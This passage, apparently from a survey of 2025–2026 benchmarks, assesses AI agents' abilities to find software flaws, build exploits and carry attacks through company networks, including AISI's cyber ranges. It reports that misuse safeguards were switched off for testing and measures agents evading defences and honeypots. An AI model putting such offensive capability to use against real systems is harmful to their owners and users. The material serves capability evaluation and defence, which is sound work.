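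Lbath and colleagues' figures support this explanation. Maintainers fixed 94% of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep agent had reported by October 2026, but only 24% of the 2,118 in Patch the Planet. Big Sleep's programme selects its reports carefully, while Patch the Planet sends them in bulk. Bulk reporting had the same problem before language models. Between 2019 and 2023, 26% of reports from syzbot, an automatic tester for operating system kernels, were fixed within 90 days. The programmes differ in the age and severity of the flaws they report, so how they report them may not be the only cause of the difference in fix rates. Lbath and colleagues also found that three vendors who ran AI searches on their own code shipped many times more fixes than before. AI search seems to help most when the people who run it can also fix the flaws.

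None of this shows that writing a patch has become harder for an agent than finding a flaw. Lbath and colleagues report that agents could find flaws in real software without human help by mid-2025 and patch them by October 2025. They warn that few sources publish how often patches are correct, so repair is less well measured than discovery.

### Flaws that cause no crash

The furniture company's website would not crash if it showed one customer another's invoice. The code would be wrong only because the company has a rule that an invoice belongs to the customer who placed the order. On a site where colleagues share invoices, the same code would be correct. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is why ordinary scanning tools miss such flaws. A scanner can apply the same general rule about unsafe input to different programs, but it has no access to each company's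 policy on who may see what.

Agents do find such flaws in live software. Most of Anthropic's published records concern memory errors, but they also include a login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat and a faulty permission check in the code-hosting program Gitea.

In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents succeed on flaws of this kind. Their test, AnonVul, contains 132 flaws that break an application's own rules and became public between January 2025 and March 2026. Success is shown by a hidden monitor in each application rather than by a crash. The monitor detects the forbidden result, such as an ordinary user holding an administrator's access token. The researchers confirmed that it responds in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. Each agent had one attempt with only the running application and another with the source code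 as well, with limits of 20 minutes and $5.

In October 2026 the best agent on AnonVul, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18.2%, and all six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws. GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of CyberGym-E2E tasks, but much of the gap between its two scores may come from what each test counts, rather than from flaws without a crash being harder to find. AnonVul gives credit only for the intended flaw. With source code, GPT-5.4 found that flaw in 25.0% of attempts, close to the 22.2% of CyberGym-E2E tasks in which it found and repaired the recorded flaw. The programs, limits and requirements differ too much for this to show that the two kinds of flaw are equally hard to find.

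Failed attempts give clearer evidence that the missing signal matters. Yang and colleagues sorted all 1,353 failures by cause, and in the largest group, at 35%, the agent never worked out which rule the application should enforce. In the Gitea task, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but did not realise that a software release was still unpublished, so it never tested whether the wrong person could download it. In another 14% of failures, the agent misjudged its own results. For example, MiniMax M2.5 treated a page as a success because the server had returned a normal status code, although the page showed a message that the user was not authorised. With a memory checker, the agent does not have to judge for itself whether an attack worked.

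Extra time and money did not help much. The researchers raised the limits to an hour and $50 for ten flaws that no agent had found. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those would have stayed within the original limits. The providers' safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest model in the experiment has no score. These were ten of the hardest flaws, and a larger budget might help more with the others.

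Knowing which software it was attacking helped an agent considerably more. Yang and colleagues normally remove product names and other identifying details from the applications. When they restored the names on 20 tasks, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 40.8%. Shi and colleagues had found no comparable effect when they compared flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 completed 19.4% of the earlier tasks and 18.8% of the later ones. GPT-5.2 completed 21.7% of the earlier tasks and 13.0% of the later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

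These findings can both be right. Comparing dates tests whether a model remembers a particular flaw, and in CyberGym-E2E the agent could see the project's name in either case. Seeing the name also lets a model use general knowledge of how the product works and where it has failed before. Attackers usually know the names of the products they target, so the higher AnonVul figure may be more realistic for well-known software, while the lower figure seems a better guide for systems a company built for itself.

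Agents also miss these flaws because they stop looking too early. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications, and in October 2026 they gave MiniMax-2.5 the source code and up to 200 turns for each audit. It found three of the flaws. It stopped after 59 turns on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it declared the audit finished. The applications have a median of 220 routes, the addresses at which they accept requests, and any of these could lack a check. Going straight for a likely flaw is a poor way to search that many routes for a missing check, though it worked well on Koyalwar's web challenges.

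ABSENTIA, the harness Duarte and colleagues built, first lists the routes and then sends the same model to each one. At every route, the agent writes down the rules the code should enforce and looks for a request that would break them. With this harness, MiniMax-2.5 found 19 of the 30 flaws, though two of those count for little because it also reported them in the repaired version. Of the 11 flaws it missed, three were on routes that were not on the list, and the other eight were on routes the agent read but misjudged. This thoroughness also produces false alarms, and a second model confirmed only 51% of what ABSENTIA reported.

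Repairing an access-control flaw can be easy once the rule is clear. In Duarte and colleagues' example, the repair is one extra condition that ties each invoice to its owner. Checking the repair is harder than in CyberGym-E2E, because there is no crash that a working patch would stop, and the developers' tests may not help. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a study of 46 such flaws in six applications, notes that built-in tests mostly cover general functions and rarely touch the particular pages and user roles involved. A patch could pass all of those tests and still let users open other people's invoices.

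## How often do agents turn a known flaw into a working attack?

An attacker who can open another customer's invoice on the furniture company's website needs to do nothing more, because the goal is to read it. The crash in the photo reader is of little use until the attacker can control how the program fails and make it run their code or reveal files it should protect.

Agents are much better at crashing a program through a known flaw than at turning that flaw into a working attack. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored both on the same 100 tasks in November 2026. GPT-5.6 triggered the target flaw in 88 tasks and completed an exploit in 20. The counts were 85 and 6 for Claude Opus 5, and 64 and 0 for Kimi K3.

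### Why a crash may lead nowhere

Some memory errors can't become exploits. A program might read one byte too many and stop, which gives an attacker no influence over what it does next. Impossible tasks explain only part of the gap, though. At least one agent exploited 22 of the CyberBinGym tasks, but Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13 of those, and Kimi K3 on 17. Wijayadi and colleagues compared the records and found that unsuccessful agents often stopped at the crash or kept to a theory that their own tests had contradicted.

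In this test, GPT-5.6 exploited a larger share of the most complex tasks (11 of 40) than of the simplest (3 of 20), possibly because a larger program gives an attacker more to work with after triggering the flaw. These groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance.

The makers of compilers and operating systems have also spent decades adding protections that assume programs contain flaws and try to make those flaws useless. They fall into three broad groups:

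- Memory protections hide or guard the contents of a program's memory. The operating system can load the program at a different random address each time, so an attacker does not know where anything is. The compiler can add secret check values, and the program stops if an error has overwritten one.
- A sandbox confines the part of a program that handles untrusted input. Browsers run the code on web pages this way, so an attacker who takes over that code still can't reach the user's files.
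- A hardened kernel protects the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware for every program on the machine. It randomises its own layout and denies ordinary programs some of the features through which they could attack it.

With these protections on, an attacker often needs several steps to work in a row, and sometimes a second flaw. An agent that gets each of four independent steps right 80% of the time completes all four in 41% of attempts.

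### Known flaws in programs, browsers and the Linux kernel

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest test of this stage. It contains 898 real flaws that developers have since repaired. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 from V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 from the Linux kernel.

Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it had to use that flaw to read a flag that only unauthorised code can reach. It had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the target's protections switched off. The model developers also switched off their misuse filters for the researchers. The last column of the table shows how many of its successes each model could repeat after the researchers turned the target's protections back on.

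| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) | Repeated with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 |
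| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 |

The strongest models exploited V8 flaws about as often as flaws in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 20.5% of V8 tasks and 20.6% of ordinary-program tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 14.6% and 13.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that V8 is substantially harder to exploit. The counts of successes suggest this, but the test has far fewer V8 tasks.

The kernel was harder for both, at 6.2% for Mythos Preview and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, and no other model solved more than one kernel task. Many programs use the kernel's memory at once, which makes its layout hard to predict. Some kernel flaws also depend on split-second timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a kernel crash gives an agent little information about what went wrong.

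These percentages understate the agents' abilities for two reasons. First, some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, since nobody has a working exploit for every task. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within two hours, out of 239 solved across all the study's runs, including some longer ones. Second, the agents often captured the flag through a different flaw, which did not count but would be just as useful to an attacker. Counting those, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, about a quarter of the tasks each.

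Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than it looks. Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests, and the model had additional instructions. Only Claude judged whether Mythos Preview's exploits used the intended flaw, while other companies' models had a second judge. In a check against human reviewers, Claude wrongly accepted two of 58 exploits.

Some of the low scores come from agents that gave up or refused. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The public would also have got much less out of GPT-5.5 than the researchers did. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, it completed no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had run any tools.

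### How much protections reduce success

Of the seven models' 369 successes, 69 still worked when the researchers turned on standard protections. Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 (5.0% of all tasks), and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of its 120 (2.3%). Wang and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-5.4 gained full control of V8 from an error that was harmless in the released version, but it could not do this with the protections on.

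Part of the loss is chance, because agents often fail to repeat their own exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks under the same conditions. Their published rates work out to seven successes on five tasks, and GPT-5.6 solved only two of those tasks more than once. On these figures, an agent that exploits a flaw in one run has about a two-in-seven chance of exploiting it again in another.

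They also took the 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 had exploited, rebuilt the programs with standard protections and ran the agent again. It still triggered the flaw in 15 tasks but completed only two exploits. If the two-in-seven rate applied here too, the agent would have repeated only about six exploits even without the protections. The fall from 20 to two therefore probably exaggerates the effect of the protections.

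In ExploitGym, standard protections stopped the weaker models almost completely. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 had 38 successes between them with protections off and none with protections on, while GPT-5.4 fell from 54 to three. Chance is a poor explanation for these drops. The two strongest models still got past the protections a substantial minority of the time.

Protections also changed the comparison between the two strongest models. With protections on, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept three of its 27. The gap was similarly wide on ExploitBench, a test of 41 V8 flaws that Carnegie Mellon University researchers released in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached full control on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. In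 Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd, who worked on ExploitBench, warns against applying its results to other software, such as web applications, where results might differ.

### Current products with no planted flaw

The flaws in ExploitGym are old, and the agent knows each one is there. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses current products such as phones, databases and hosted services. The agent gets a goal and a starting point but no hints, and Irregular plants no flaws. Some challenges require the agent to find a new flaw, and others can be solved with a known one, so the score combines discovery and exploitation.

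In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) lists some of the factors in that prediction, including how much of the code the agent can see, how many people have already examined the product, how many steps an attack needs and how strong the defences are.

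| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Below the Elite level, the predicted difficulty did not match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Most of Astra's improvement over Sol came on Easy challenges, where Sol had failed 86% of the time. Irregular's human-style difficulty estimates seem to have missed whatever was stopping Sol.

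Neither model solved an Elite challenge, and Irregular says that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra did run code on a widely used open-source database server, including the latest release at the time. It also exploited a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. An attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation.

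Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra together with its developer, OpenAI, so these results are not independent. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either score alone, because both were given the same version of the test.

### How quickly agents have improved

Forescout, a security company, tested AI models on the same two exploit tasks in 2025 and 2026. Both tasks use small programs from a public hacking game, and one is harder. Of the more than 50 models Forescout tested between February and April 2025, 66% failed the simpler task and 93% failed the harder one. In 2026, it tested eight models. Four solved the simpler task, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder one.

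The failure rates are not directly comparable. The 2025 group included many weak open models and chatbots sold on criminal forums, while the 2026 group consisted of newer versions of the previous year's best models and others that had done well in outside tests. This difference makes the improvement look larger than it was. But the 2026 models also had a harder job, because they had to work as agents without the researcher who, in 2025, ran the commands, interpreted the errors and steered the model away from mistakes.

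The loss of human help may explain why Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder task in 2026 after the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved it in 2025. Forescout saw the newer model lose track of its plan after small command errors. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both tasks, so its skill was not tested. The clearest sign of progress is that two models completed both tasks alone, which no model had done a year earlier. Forescout sells security products, including an AI suite called VistaroAI, and may benefit if readers worry about AI attacks. Both tasks are also tiny compared with the programs in ExploitGym.

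Tests on Firefox show a larger jump over a shorter time. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The browser's protections were off in this test too, and the numbers come from the models' developer.

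In the newest result, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model it launched on 6 November 2026, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026). Only authorised security researchers can use the model (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

This 48.5% is not comparable with the 17.5% that Mythos Preview scored in May. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported OpenAI's earlier ExploitGym figures, including 25.95% for GPT-5.5. That is about 233 of the 898 tasks, nearly twice the 120 that Wang and colleagues counted for the same model. OpenAI may have allowed more time or counted flags that the agent captured through other flaws.

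OpenAI's scores are more useful when compared with one another, assuming that OpenAI scored all three models in the same way. They rose from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November. Some of the rise may be because the newer models refuse fewer tasks. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came between GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, to refuse fewer high-risk security tasks as well as to perform better.

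### What the agent knows at the start

A proof of concept helps an agent a great deal. Jang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on 25 Linux and 20 Windows kernel tasks. They gave the agent a description of the flaw and its patch, either alone or with a proof of concept. The best agent, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, solved 15 of the 45 tasks without the proof of concept and 31 with it.

Opus 4.6 did much better here than in ExploitGym, where it succeeded on only one of 193 kernel tasks. It had an input that triggered the flaw in both cases, and the difference probably comes from the goal. Jang and colleagues asked for one building block of an attack, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of kernel memory, whereas ExploitGym requires a complete exploit.

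An attacker can also learn about a flaw from a software update by comparing the new version with the old one, although most users receive updates as compiled programs without source code. In CyberBinGym, the agent gets both versions and no description of the flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 with only the old version on 20 of the tasks. With both versions, it exploited five programs instead of two and triggered the flaw in 90% of these tasks instead of 55%. Adding a written description of the flaw on 50 tasks made no clear difference, and GPT-5.6's successes went from 12 to 10.

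Even a working exploit may need changes before it works somewhere else. In *php2shell* (2026), the security company Hacktron gave five models an exploit for a recent flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. After more than 20 hours, GLM-5.3 had it working on a local copy but not on the target. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step. Hacktron suggests that this difficulty helps explain why there was no public evidence of large-scale attacks by late October, although millions of servers were vulnerable. However, the test covered a single flaw and was run by a company in the security business, and attackers may have had other reasons not to attack.

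### What time and money can buy

More time helps only some models. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, so its score in the table depends partly on the time limit.

Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. On 20 CyberBinGym tasks, GPT-5.6 completed no exploits with reasoning switched off and five at the highest setting, while the average cost per task rose from $2.33 to $31.42. Extra attempts also helped, though by less each time. The share of tasks exploited at least once was 11.7% after one attempt, 20% after two and 25% after three.

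A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per working exploit. On CyberBinGym, Opus 5 cost $14.90 per task and GPT-5.6 cost $28.11, but GPT-5.6 succeeded more often, so its cost per success was about $141, compared with $248 for Opus 5. In ExploitGym, the same calculation gives about $259 for GPT-5.5 and $423 for the older GPT-5.4. These costs are low for a skilled attacker, but they apply to targets without full protections. If the cost per attempt stayed the same and GPT-5.5 succeeded on only the 21 tasks it solved with protections on, each exploit would cost nearly $1,500.

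Protections appear to make the most difference to agents' success, since they stopped the weaker models almost entirely and made attacks more expensive for the strongest. Good starting information comes next, and extra time or money mainly helps models that can already write exploits. The furniture company can't limit an attacker's budget, but it can turn on protections and install updates promptly. Its forgotten test copy probably has neither, and an attacker can use each missing update to work out where to look.

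## Can agents carry an attack through a whole network?

An attacker who takes over the furniture company's web server controls only one machine, and the customer records are in a database on another. To reach it, they must find out which other machines the server can contact, obtain a login that works on one of them, gain higher rights there, and then repeat much of the process. Each step may be routine, but the attack succeeds only if the agent completes them all and carries what it learned on one machine to the next.

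Agents could do single tasks before they could link them together. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes an April 2025 contest between AI teams and 403 human teams, held by the training company Hack The Box. The AI teams matched the humans on the easy challenges, most of which were one-step problems, solving 19 of 20. The humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. The article gives no scores for the harder challenges, and Hack The Box was launching a product for testing agents at the time.

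### The arithmetic of a long attack

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. The agent would finish only about 38% of its attacks (0.97^32 ≈ 0.38). To finish 60%, it would need to get each step right about 98.4% of the time. That improvement would be hard to detect by testing single steps, because over 100 tasks the agent would go from about three failures to one or two.

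Real agents break every assumption in this model. The most important assumption is that one failure ends the attack, but an agent can usually try again. An agent that succeeds at each step only 80% of the time would finish a 32-step attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. If it can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, it gets through each step 99.2% of the time and finishes about 77% of its attacks. It may also find another route to its target through a second machine if it is blocked on the first.

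But the tries are rarely independent. An agent that has misunderstood a system tends to repeat its mistake, as Shi and colleagues found when they let agents retry failed tasks without guidance. Some mistakes also make the next attempt harder, as when too many wrong passwords lock an account. The agent's record of its own work grows with every step, so a login it saw on the third machine may be buried under pages of output when the agent needs it on the ninth.

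Steps also differ in difficulty. An attack with 31 steps at a 99.9% success rate and one at 39% has the same 38% chance of success as an attack with 32 steps at 97%. An agent facing the first attack needs help with one step, while an agent facing the second needs to become more reliable at all of them. A count of finished attacks can't distinguish these cases, so it helps to know where the failed runs stopped.

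### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began building cyber ranges because capture-the-flag tasks could not test whether agents can carry an attack through a whole network. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticises those tasks for their limited complexity and realism, and for representing defensive monitoring poorly. In AISI's ranges, experts arrange machines, services and flaws into a sequence. AISI explains that the sequence starts when the attacker first has access to the network, so the ranges mostly measure what happens after that.

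The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's other range that spring, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Success on an office network is weak evidence that a model can attack industrial equipment, because the devices and the protocols they use are different.

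Mythos Preview's result allows a rough check of the simple arithmetic. The model succeeded on 73% of AISI's single expert-level tasks. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as one of those tasks and a single failure ended the run, it would finish about once in 24,000 runs. It did finish, so most of the steps must be easier than an expert-level task, or the model must have recovered from many of its failures, and probably both are true.

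AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The test range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI said it could not be sure how the model would do against a well-defended system.

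### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a range meant to be much harder. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separate groups of Windows machines, for corporate work, management and research. The protections include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, which is software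 that watches each machine for signs of attack. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and its goal was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route. The designers of a planned sequence know that each step is possible and leads somewhere, but in Zero Energy the agent had to find out whether any route existed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

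| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

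Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed all 12 times about one time in 20. The result also depended on the token budget. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, so the limit of 50 million that AISI had used for some of its single tasks in April would have stopped at least half of the runs before they finished.

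Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be on a real network of this kind. The largest was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The runs therefore show little about whether either model could have got in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake alone does not explain the two successes. AISI plans to correct it and to test future models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

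The network also had no security operations centre. Its endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that isolate sensitive data such as stored logins, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' misuse safeguards, so members of the public could not have got the same results by asking.

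Other differences are harder to weigh. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. It also has no real users, who make mistakes that attackers can exploit, and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. A tidy network may be harder to attack than the furniture company's, with its abandoned test copy of the shop.

AISI ran every test with the internet off, which held the models back because they could not look anything up. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks the models might do even better with a stronger harness, more money or human guidance. It has not measured how useful they would be to a human attacker. AISI treats the scores as a minimum. That seems right for the work inside the network, but the accidental head start makes it doubtful for an attack from outside.

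Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC usually sees. He also expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the best models by four to six months.

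Zero Energy leaves out the cloud, but AISI has separate evidence from one of its own cloud systems. One frontier model found a five-step attack that started from a misconfiguration and gave an ordinary user access to other users' work and data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is a single case, on a system whose owners invited the search, but it does show an agent linking steps on a real system that was not built as a test.

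### Breaking in compared with moving on

AISI does not publish its ranges for others to run. In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues from Fudan University released *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, an open alternative that tests agents on two parts of an attack. In the web part, the agent must find and exploit as many of the 110 flaws in 15 real applications as it can. In the network part, it must take over as many vulnerable machines as it can across eight simulated company networks, which have 156 machines in total. Only 43 of those machines lie on an attack route, and the rest are there to waste the attacker's time.

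Each agent attempted every task three times, with no hints beyond a starting address. The table shows the average over the three runs and the share of targets the agent achieved at least once.

| Agent | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, at least once | Network targets, average | Network targets, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
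| Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 in Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored twice as high on the network part as on the web part, but this doesn't show that moving through a network is easier than breaking into a website. The web score counts flaws, so an agent gets little credit for finding the one flaw it would need to get in, while the network score counts machines, including the first one the agent breaks into. Agents also had 500 steps for a network and only 150 for a website. For the other five agents, the two averages differ by four points or less, and the Opus 4.7 network figure leaves out 12 runs in which the model refused to continue.

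On the websites, agents mostly failed because they never reached the page with the flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. Its success rate fell by an average of about a quarter with each extra interaction, although the deeper flaws may also be harder in other ways. Telling agents which pages contained flaws raised their scores by up to 22 points.

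Knowing where to look helped agents less inside the networks. A map of the network gave several agents little benefit. When Liu and colleagues also told the agents which weaknesses the machines had, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, but it still missed more than half of the targets. The agent still had to link the steps of the attack by deciding which machine to approach first, how to reach it, and what to take from it.

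Agents chose targets poorly and spent many steps on machines that had no weakness. An experienced tester would rank the machines by what they run and what they might lead to. Agents also failed to use the access they gained. One route started at the company's internal wiki, which held logins for its source code system. The code there contained the flaw that gave access to the last machine. Agents took over the wiki's server but did not search it properly, so they never found the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, failed on the same cases in the same way.

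An attacker's success on one machine often depends on reading what is stored there. The wiki's pages, for example, were more useful than the computer it ran on. Agents that treat each machine as a separate puzzle consider the task finished once they take the machine over. This habit may come partly from practice on capture-the-flag tasks, which usually end when a machine is captured, though Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

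GPT-5.5 did sometimes link its steps. On one range, it broke into an outward-facing machine, found a login there that worked on a second machine deeper in the network, and used that machine to reach a third. It did not reach the last machine because it did not find the login it needed. Its results also varied a good deal between runs. Against one service, it failed with a standard attack tool in one run and got in with an exploit it wrote itself in another.

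These scores come from agents with two hours per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have turned all 12 of its successes into failures. The newer models might also do much better on AgentCyberRange, but nobody had published their scores on it when they came out. Liu and colleagues' range leaves out Windows domain attacks, which Zero Energy tests, so the two results differ in the attacks tested as well as the models.

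### Single tasks, whole scenarios and hiding

In September 2026, Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on single tasks and whole attacks, alongside FrontierCyber, its test on current products. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 short, well-defined tasks of three kinds. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan an attack and carry it out to the end, adapting when something goes wrong.

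| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on network attack tasks but 27% on scenarios, so an agent that does well on single tasks can still fail most attempts at a full scenario. If each step succeeded independently 94% of the time, a chain of about 21 steps would succeed 27% of the time. The two scores can't be converted into each other, however, because Irregular does not publish the number of steps and its scenarios may need skills that the network tasks don't cover. The network tasks left little room to measure further progress, while the scenario score more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once but averaged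 59%, so it often failed on scenarios it was able to solve.

As with FrontierCyber, Irregular ran these tests together with OpenAI, so the scores are not independent.

Evasion, which means acting without being stopped or noticed by a target's defences, is the exception to this progress. Irregular gives no reason for the flat score, but the small number of tasks may be part of it. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once and never failed a task of the other two kinds, so the two challenges it never solved were both evasion tasks. If there were eight evasion tasks, for example, those two would account for about half of the shortfall from a perfect score. An average can stay flat when a few tasks are beyond both models and the two are about equally unreliable on the rest.

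The feedback an agent gets probably matters too. An agent learns quickly from a result it can see, such as a crash, an error message or a successful login, but it gets no such signal from a defence that records an intruder and alerts only its owner. Liu and colleagues saw something like this on their ranges. When antivirus software visibly removed a file, agents noticed and soon recovered. The same agents repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy services that exist only to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs, but mostly carried on.

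Agents also have less to learn from in advance. Manuals for scanning tools and catalogues of known flaws are public, but the makers of detection software have good reason to keep their rules private, and the rules change. This could plausibly explain a low score, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model that improved so much elsewhere gained only one point. Irregular would need to publish the individual tasks before anyone could tell whether agents lack knowledge or feedback.

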